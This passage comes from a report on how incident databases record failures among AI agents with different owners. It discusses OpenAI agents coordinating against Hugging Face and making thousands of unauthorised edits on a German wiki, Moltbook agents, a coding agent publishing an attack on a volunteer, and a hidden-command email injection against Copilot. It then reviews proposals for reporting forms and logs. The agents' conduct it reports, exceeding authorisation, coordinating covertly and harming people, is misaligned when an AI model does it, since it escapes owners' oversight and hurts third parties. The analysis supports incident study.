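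So the victim had an excellent record of what the agents did to it but still could not identify their owner. To learn how the agents had coordinated, investigators needed OpenAI's records. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research (OpenAI, 2026). According to Redwood Research, two METR staff and its own chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Because OpenAI owned every agent, the investigators needed only its permission. If half the agents had belonged to a competitor, the investigators would also have needed the competitor's permission, and the competitor would first have had to know that its agents were involved.

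The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) lists OpenAI as developer and deployer, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed. The main description mentions "models", but only an editor's note states that the agents coordinated, through infrastructure they had created. Readers of the record can therefore learn about the interaction, but they could not find it by filtering the database. The loss is small when the agents have a single owner, because the record names the company that holds nearly all the missing evidence.

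An earlier episode came much closer to going unrecorded. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers, on 24 May 2026. On 2 June a volunteer moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped almost completely on 22 June. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the activity in late August because they were searching for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

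Somebody had therefore seen the symptoms within ten days, but the public did not learn what they were for about three months. The moderator sensibly judged the posts to be spam, as thousands of strange posts on an old website usually are. The researchers could correct that judgement because the edits were on a public page, much as Eisen could work out the book-price spiral from Amazon's listings. If the agents had used a private database, its owner might have deleted the clutter without reporting anything.

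How a company classifies such an event may also affect where it reports it. SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI describes these hijacks as misalignment incidents. People who collect security advisories may never see an incident that a company files under alignment research.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a better test of cross-owner failures because people sent their own agents there. It opened in January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were meant to post. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered accounts about two weeks after launch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework for autonomous assistants.

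The AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 1364* (2026), concerns the platform's security. It describes how researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database in under three minutes and reported finding about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million access tokens. They told Moltbook, which secured the database within hours. The MIT classifier put the incident under security vulnerabilities, with a human as the main cause. These labels are correct, because somebody had left a database open, but the same flaw on a forum for humans would have produced nearly the same record. The list of deployers includes only Moltbook and its operators, not the people whose agents used it.

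In another incident that the AI Incident Database links to Moltbook, a coding agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the agent's operator or model, so an editor would lack the ownership information needed to mark the incident as cross-owner.

The OECD's monitor comes closer to recording the interaction. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026) describes more than 100,000 agents that interacted without human oversight, "leading to" scams, security breaches, political manipulation and unauthorised control of devices. The monitor classed this as an incident. However, the AI-written summary doesn't identify any victim, particular scam or agent, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the harms required two agents. The scams, for example, may have been ordinary fraud in which a person used one agent to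 deceive someone else.

The monitor also has a separate record of the security breach, OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams* (2026), with the same date. In March it recorded a hazard, OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), based mainly on research into what interacting agents might do. A search of the monitor for interacting agents would therefore return at least three records. Two concern the same platform in the same week, and the third does not describe a specific event.

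Researchers have much better material than any of these records in Moltbook, where messages between agents with different owners are, unusually, available in one place. *Agents in the Wild* uses a public archive of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made there by 27,269 agents over nine days. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) looks for posts that tell other agents to do something, and sorts the replies into endorsement, enforcement of norms, toxicity and neutral conversation.

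The archive does not record what happened afterwards. If one agent posts a risky command and another replies that it will try it, the archive contains both messages but doesn't show whether the second agent ran the command on its owner's computer. Only that owner's logs could show it, and an owner who found a damaged file might not know that a stranger's agent had suggested the command. At Hugging Face, the damage was known before the agents' conversations came out. Moltbook's conversations were public from the beginning, but most of the possible damage was on private machines.

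### Rare, or missed?

None of the real-world incidents described above is a well-documented failure between agents with different owners. Either such failures are rare, or people rarely notice and report them.

They have probably been rare. Many of the agents in use have had little contact with other companies' agents. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, according to Help Net Security, and a coding agent typically works on its own user's files. CSET's annotators also wrote that AI systems interacted "very rarely" in the incidents they had read, although they stopped annotating in 2024. Even on Moltbook, agents may have interacted less than the number of accounts suggests. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) argues that their posts looked social but had little social substance. If the agents rarely engaged with each other's posts, they had fewer opportunities to cause harm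 together.

The evidence that people miss such failures is at least as strong. A moderator mistook the activity on DseWiki for spam, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Many companies do not know which agents they run, and a company will not report what an agent did to someone else's agent if it doesn't know it has that agent. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports a poll of cybersecurity leaders by the software company ServiceNow, in which only 53 per cent of security teams had a full and accurate list of their agents, and 24 per cent had found agents that nobody had registered.

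The same poll found that 88 per cent of UK firms had experienced a security incident involving agents within a year. This figure may be much too high, because ServiceNow sells software for managing agents and firms could count trivial events as incidents. If it were right, 554 such firms would be expected to have had more incidents in one year than the Agent Incident Registry has collected worldwide since 2022. Companies evidently don't disclose most incidents, whether or not they involve interaction between agents.

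Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. The SC Media opinion piece *Defend AI together, or fail alone* points out that an agent may act on a web page that later changes or goes offline, so investigators cannot see what the agent saw. If the agent was responding to another company's agent, the missing evidence would be the other agent's message.

Counting disclosures cannot show how common failures between agents with different owners are, because the count depends on both how many failures occur and how likely each one is to be recorded, and neither is known. Suppose that 100 failures occur among agents with a single owner and another 100 among agents with different owners. If one in five of the first group becomes public but only one in a hundred of the second, a register will hold 20 single-owner cases and one cross-owner case. It would hold the same counts if only five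 cross-owner failures had occurred and one in five of both kinds had become public.

An incident's chance of being recorded also depends heavily on who is looking. Kumar and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the largest single source is one independent security researcher's website. Removing it leaves 261 records, so that site supplied 75, none of which involved realised harm. If a similarly productive researcher spent a year testing how different companies' agents affect each other, the number of interaction records would jump, even though the agents had not become more dangerous. OpenAI owned the agents that coordinated at Hugging Face and those that coordinated on DseWiki, but outside researchers examined both cases closely, so the two cases do not show that agents with a single owner coordinate more often than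 others.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AIID, and six were in both. If the lists were independent samples of the same incidents, the total would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53. The two lists together contain 30, so about 23 would be missing from both.

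The lists are not independent, because both rely on the press and a famous incident is likely to be in both. This makes the estimate too low. Differences in how the two sets of editors write titles could make it too high. More seriously, the method can estimate only incidents that had some chance of getting onto either list. If two companies' agents overcharge a customer and nobody realises it, no newspaper will report it and the overlap between the lists cannot reveal it. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that their own duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed. They note that NASA's long-running scheme for voluntary reports of aviation incidents comes with a similar warning that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur.

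A sound estimate would also need to divide by the number of times agents with different owners dealt with each other. For Moltbook alone, the available figures range from 27,269 agents seen over nine days to 1.5 million registered accounts, and neither is a count of interactions. In Germany's petrol market, economists could use the price register to compare stations whose competitors used pricing software with stations whose competitors did not. Nobody collects equivalent data on agents, so researchers cannot yet tell whether harm occurs more often when a company's agent deals with another company's agent than when it works alone.

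## Proposed changes to how causes are classified and reported

Several proposals published since 2025 could help people record failures between systems with different owners. Some would add categories or fields to reports, and others would make it easier to identify agents and preserve their logs. A complete record of the library's loss would name each system and its owner, explain how the systems affected each other, allow for harm without a fault, and draw on evidence from more than one owner. No single proposal would achieve all of this, but together they come close.

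### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

The most detailed scheme for analysing agent incidents is in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It adapts "human factors" methods, which trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake, and divides causes into three types:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include its training data, its learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
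- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

The paper applies the scheme to the email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. The model may also have made a cognitive error by mistaking hidden commands for its user's requests. Each factor suggests a different remedy, which is a good reason to record them all.

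The paper's appendix lists dozens of factors, but none is another owner's agent. Suppose both sellers in the book-price example use language-model agents that follow the same pricing rules as before. An investigator working for bordeebook could use the scheme like this.

| Type | Possible entry for bordeebook's agent |
|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding had no price ceiling |
| Contextual factor | The agent relied on profnath's price, which was accurate but far too high |
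| Cognitive error | The agent assumed that a rival's price reflects what a book is worth |

An investigator working for profnath would write much the same thing with the names reversed. Each investigator would treat the other seller's agent as part of the environment, and neither would record that it was reacting to their own seller's agent.

The cognitive error is also questionable. The paper defines such errors as failures to perform the intended task and puts them last in the chain of causes before the incident. But bordeebook's agent did perform its intended task, so an investigator who followed the chain literally would have to find a mistake in an agent that had not made one. This is fairly easy to fix, because the paper describes its list of factors as incomplete and recommends that reporting processes let investigators add to it. "Another system's response" could become a new contextual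 factor.

### What one owner's logs would miss

The paper's recommendations on evidence are more useful for interaction failures. Developers and deployers would keep full activity logs, including prompts, outside information, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the time of each. They would also record changes to the system and details of the tools it used, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after a purchase. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest.

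An investigator can sometimes learn a lot about one owner's system from another owner's log. If bordeebook's price rose from $100 to $126.84, its log would next show profnath charging $126.63. Dividing each new profnath price by bordeebook's previous price would give 0.9983 every time, so the investigator could work out the spiral from bordeebook's records alone. But those records would not include the library, because bordeebook took no part in the sale.

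A single log is much less helpful when systems affect each other through shared equipment. In the example of the burnt-out transformer, operator A's log would record the 60 megawatts its own system moved, but not the 60 moved by operator B's.

The logs must also still exist when somebody asks for them. According to the paper, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. The paper recommends a similar default period, which a company would extend if an incident needed investigation. But an owner whose agent behaved normally has no reason to extend it. An Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If another company's agent had contributed to an incident that went undetected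 for that long, and its logs were kept for 30 days, they would have been deleted before anyone knew to ask for them.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it requires companies to keep logs for at least six months but does not specify log fields for tool use or for tasks that one agent delegates to another. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

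### Report forms with room for several systems

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template in which the reporter fills out a block of fields for each AI system that may have contributed to the incident. Each block includes an apparently optional box for "known interactions with other AI or non-AI systems relevant to the incident". A reporter could write in profnath's block that its program followed bordeebook's price, and in bordeebook's block that its program followed profnath's. That would describe the loop in both directions, which is more than most existing forms allow.

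However, the blocks have no field for the system's owner. They identify a system by the name and version of its model, so if both sellers' agents ran on the same model, the two blocks would start with identical entries. The list of contributing factors covers data, models, users, organisations, governance and "external factors", but not interaction. The template also has a field for the date the systems returned to normal, but the sellers' programs never stopped functioning normally.

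The template works reasonably well for harm that occurs without a fault. Reporters describe what each system did, separately from any causal explanation, and can tick "unknown" as the cause. The authority gives the first report a number, which the reporter quotes in later reports. If other owners could file under the same number, officials would not have to work out that two forms concerned the same transformer. The template would meet all the conditions that a form can meet if it also had a field for each system's owner and an "interaction" box in the list of factors.

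Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving agents should contain. Their list includes every message between agents, the identity each agent used, and the full chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. They recognise that components may each perform as expected but cause an incident in combination, and they leave open how to document this.

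These fields would work well if a buyer's agent overspent because of a supplier agent's messages. They would be nearly empty for the book-price example, because neither seller's program delegated anything to the other or sent it a message. Each read a price on a public page. A form for interaction failures therefore needs a field for inputs that one system took from another by any route, including a public page.

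Longer forms take more time to fill in, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting duties could burden both reporters and authorities. A required screening question, "Did another owner's system affect what happened?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", would avoid most of that burden. Only reporters who answered "yes" would see the detailed fields. The question would serve the same purpose as the OECD's criterion 24, but everyone would have to answer it. If an authority received 1,000 reports a year, the question took a minute to answer, and 20 reporters each spent an hour on the detailed fields, the total would be about 37 hours. Requiring the detailed fields from everyone would take 1,000 hours.

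### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion as codes

A screening question identifies interaction failures but does not sort them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and on whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, one model had learned US driving rules and another Indian ones, so they yielded to emergency vehicles on opposite sides. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.
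- **Conflict:** agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that is worse than it had to be, because an alternative would have helped at least one of them without hurting the others. Overfishing a shared lake is an example.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, usually at somebody else's expense. Nobody needs to have intended it.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, or mechanisms that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (abilities or goals that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

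"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" classifies its own 13 case studies by risk factor and failure mode, which is a good test of whether coders could use the categories. It assigns every case at least one risk factor, but it assigns five of them no failure mode. One of the five is the 2010 stock market crash, which it lists under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics. It lists the German petrol stations case under collusion, which is a failure mode.

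The book-price episode appears twice in their report, once as an example of collusion in markets and once as a simple feedback loop, which is a type of destabilising dynamics. Classifying it as a feedback loop is easy to defend, since each program's output was the other's input. Collusion is doubtful, because Profnath's program undercut its rival every day, as a competitor should, and neither seller made money from the high prices. A coder could even classify the episode as conflict, because both sellers might have been better off with prices that somebody would pay. Of collusion, conflict and miscoordination, only miscoordination clearly does not fit.

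Coders would probably disagree about the shared transformer as well. Both operators wanted to keep it working, which suggests miscoordination. But each system protected its own operator's lines at the expense of the shared equipment, which makes the case look like conflict. To decide, a coder would need to know the operators' priorities, which a news report is unlikely to include.

The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion is still worth recording where the evidence allows, because it affects the remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed framework for governing groups of AI agents, argues that miscoordination is a "proper failure" that engineers can reduce with common communication standards and better error handling. It argues that conflict and collusion result from agents pursuing what benefits them, so better communication would not be enough. Coders for a database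 that accepted only malfunctions might record miscoordination but leave out conflict and collusion.

Causes would be easier to code with better evidence, such as agents' step-by-step logs, which public incident reports rarely include. A separate paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), contrasts Hammond and colleagues' categories with MAST, the taxonomy of coordination failures based on such logs. MAST has fourteen failure modes and comes with more than 1,600 annotated logs from seven multi-agent frameworks.

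Whoever tests these codes should also be careful about how they measure agreement, because coders can appear to agree very well about rare events. Suppose two people each read 1,000 records and mark 20 as interaction failures, but only 10 are the same records. They agree on 980 records, or 98 per cent. Two people who each picked 20 records at random would agree on about 96 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

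κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.49 is mediocre.

The risk factors seem a better starting point for incident records than the three failure modes. Coders could choose several and mark each as "known" or "potential", as they already do in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. They could leave the failure mode blank unless the agents' objectives were clear.

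### Identifying agents and preserving evidence

A record can name a system's owner only if somebody can find out who that is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult even when the harm is obvious. The victim sees what the agent did and where its traffic came from. The company that supplies the model has logs linked to a customer's account, but it cannot easily tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. In the Hugging Face incident, these two sets of evidence were matched only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's connected.

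They propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could ask the model supplier to search a short period of its logs for a particular interaction. The supplier could then identify the account without requiring every agent to reveal its owner all the time. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It also works only if somebody suspects a particular agent. The library might ask about profnath's program, which sold it the book, but would have no reason to ask about bordeebook's.

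Other proposals would give agents identifiers before an incident occurs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent have a permanent identifier, cryptographically linked to its model version and settings and included in every log entry. This would distinguish agents that run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues also recommend identifiers, partly because agents could then build up reputations. Identifiers will take time to introduce, though, and Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

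Once investigators know the owners, they need logs they can trust. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers agents from different organisations. Each organisation keeps its own log, which records the agent that made a request, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details, which is a short code that changes if the details change. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one and the organisation's signature, so later tampering is easier to detect. When an agent sends a request to another organisation, the receiving organisation checks the agent's identity and logs the actions it allows.

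With this design, someone investigating a dispute between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent would have two records to compare, but would still need access to both. The logs would show that an agent had acted, but not necessarily why. The design would also not record the link between the two booksellers' programs, since neither sent the other a request.

Companies may object that logs reveal trade secrets. Storing hashes instead of the details gives prices little protection unless the design adds random data before hashing. There are only a million possible prices below $10,000, to the cent, so someone who knows the other details could use a computer to try them all in about a second.

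Competition law is a more serious obstacle. If profnath and bordeebook exchanged logs to investigate the spiral, each would learn the other's pricing rule and could use it to keep prices high. Rivals who share such information may break the law even if they mean well. Each seller should therefore send its log separately to a regulator or an independent investigator, who could publish the explanation without the sellers' settings. The investigations of the 2010 crash and the Überlingen collision likewise relied on a public body to combine the records.

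### Confidential reports and near misses

Owners have more reason to report an incident if doing so does not expose them to punishment or publicity. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that Article 73 of the AI Act follow an approach similar to the EU's rules on aviation occurrences, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. Those rules require authorities to remove identifying details and, under a "just culture", generally not to punish people for honest mistakes they report. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because fears of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting there.

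Confidential reporting would be particularly useful for near misses, because an owner who sees a strange pattern and corrects it may be the only person who ever knows about it. Profnath's owner apparently noticed the absurd price in 2011 and reset it, and could have told a confidential scheme what happened without admitting wrongdoing. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, but find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

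However, the authority should remove names only after it has compared the reports, and before it publishes them. If profnath and bordeebook both reported the spiral and the authority deleted their names on arrival, nobody could match the two reports.

To protect privacy in public versions, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard reports that use categories instead of narrative, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of cases. But most current schemas can explain an interaction only in the free-text description, so removing it from public reports makes a category for interactions more important. That category would have few cases at first, and combining it with "retail" and "books" could reveal the companies. An authority could publish only the broad category and give investigators the full account, which fits Pustozerova and colleagues' suggestion that the level of detail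 should depend on who receives the report.

They also warn that an attacker could deliberately cause a reportable incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information. This is another reason to keep the logs separate from the published report.

### A sample record

The illustrative record below, based on the invented library purchase, combines the most useful parts of these proposals.

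**Illustration: summary of the incident**

- **Harm:** a university library paid $1,076 for a book that had cost about $100 ten rounds earlier, a loss of about $976.
- **Owners involved:** three.
- **Interaction contributed to the harm:** yes (known).
- **How the systems interacted:** each seller's program set its price as a multiple of the other's. The product of the multipliers was about 1.2684, so prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a round.
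- **Risk factor:** destabilising dynamics, feedback loop (known).
- **Failure mode:** left blank, because the evidence does not establish collusion.
- **Linked reports:** the library's report; requests to both sellers pending.

**Illustration: the systems**

| | Profnath's pricing program | Bordeebook's pricing program | The library's purchasing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Profnath | Bordeebook | The library |
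| Input from another system | Bordeebook's price | Profnath's price | Both sellers' prices |
| Response | Charged 0.9983 times that price | Charged 1.270589 times that price | Bought the cheaper copy |
| Worked as intended? | Yes (potential; inferred from prices) | Yes (potential; inferred from prices) | Yes (known) |
| Result if the system had not acted | Library pays $100 | Library pays $99.83 | Prices keep rising, but the library does not buy automatically |
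| Missing safeguard | Price ceiling | Price ceiling | Spending limit |
| Evidence | Public prices | Public prices | Order log and invoice |

For the two sellers, "had not acted" means keeping a fixed price of $100. If either had done so, the library would have bought profnath's copy for about $100. This row applies the but-for test to each system, so a reader can see that the loss depended on all three.

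The row should accept groups of systems as well as single ones. If a third seller followed bordeebook's rule, for example, the but-for test would miss both that seller and bordeebook unless the investigator removed them together. The row should also allow "disputed" as an answer for events like the 2010 crash, where specialists still disagreed years later about one trader's role.

On the day of the purchase, the library could probably fill in only its own column and the price it had paid. It would mark the other columns "unknown", which would still be useful because an official could see whom to ask and what to ask.

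### Old records and responsibility

New fields can make it harder to compare new records with old ones, especially where a database allows only one category per incident. If MIT's classifier moved 20 of the 253 incidents under "Lack of capability or robustness" to "Multi-agent risks", the first category would shrink by 8 per cent even though the incidents were the same. A separate question about interaction would avoid this because every incident would keep its old category. Older records should be marked "not assessed" until somebody checks them, since a blank could look like a "no".

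Some loss of comparability is unavoidable. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". They also see value in applying several taxonomies to the same incidents, because each can help answer a different question.

A more troubling objection is that if a form accepts "interaction" as a cause, each company can blame the combination of systems and change nothing. The law may not prevent this. Hammond and colleagues note that it is often unclear who is liable for harm caused by even one agent, particularly if neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have expected the harm. They suggest that joint and several liability could help when several parties are liable but their shares are unclear. Under that rule, a victim can recover the full loss from any one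 of the liable parties, who must then settle the shares among themselves.

An incident record should not try to decide liability, but it can make the excuse harder to use. The sample record has separate rows for whether a program worked as intended and which safeguard it lacked, so bordeebook could truthfully answer "yes" to the first but would still have to enter "price ceiling" in the second. The form should also require anyone who reports an interaction to name the input from the other system and describe how their own system responded, or to answer "unknown" if they can do neither.
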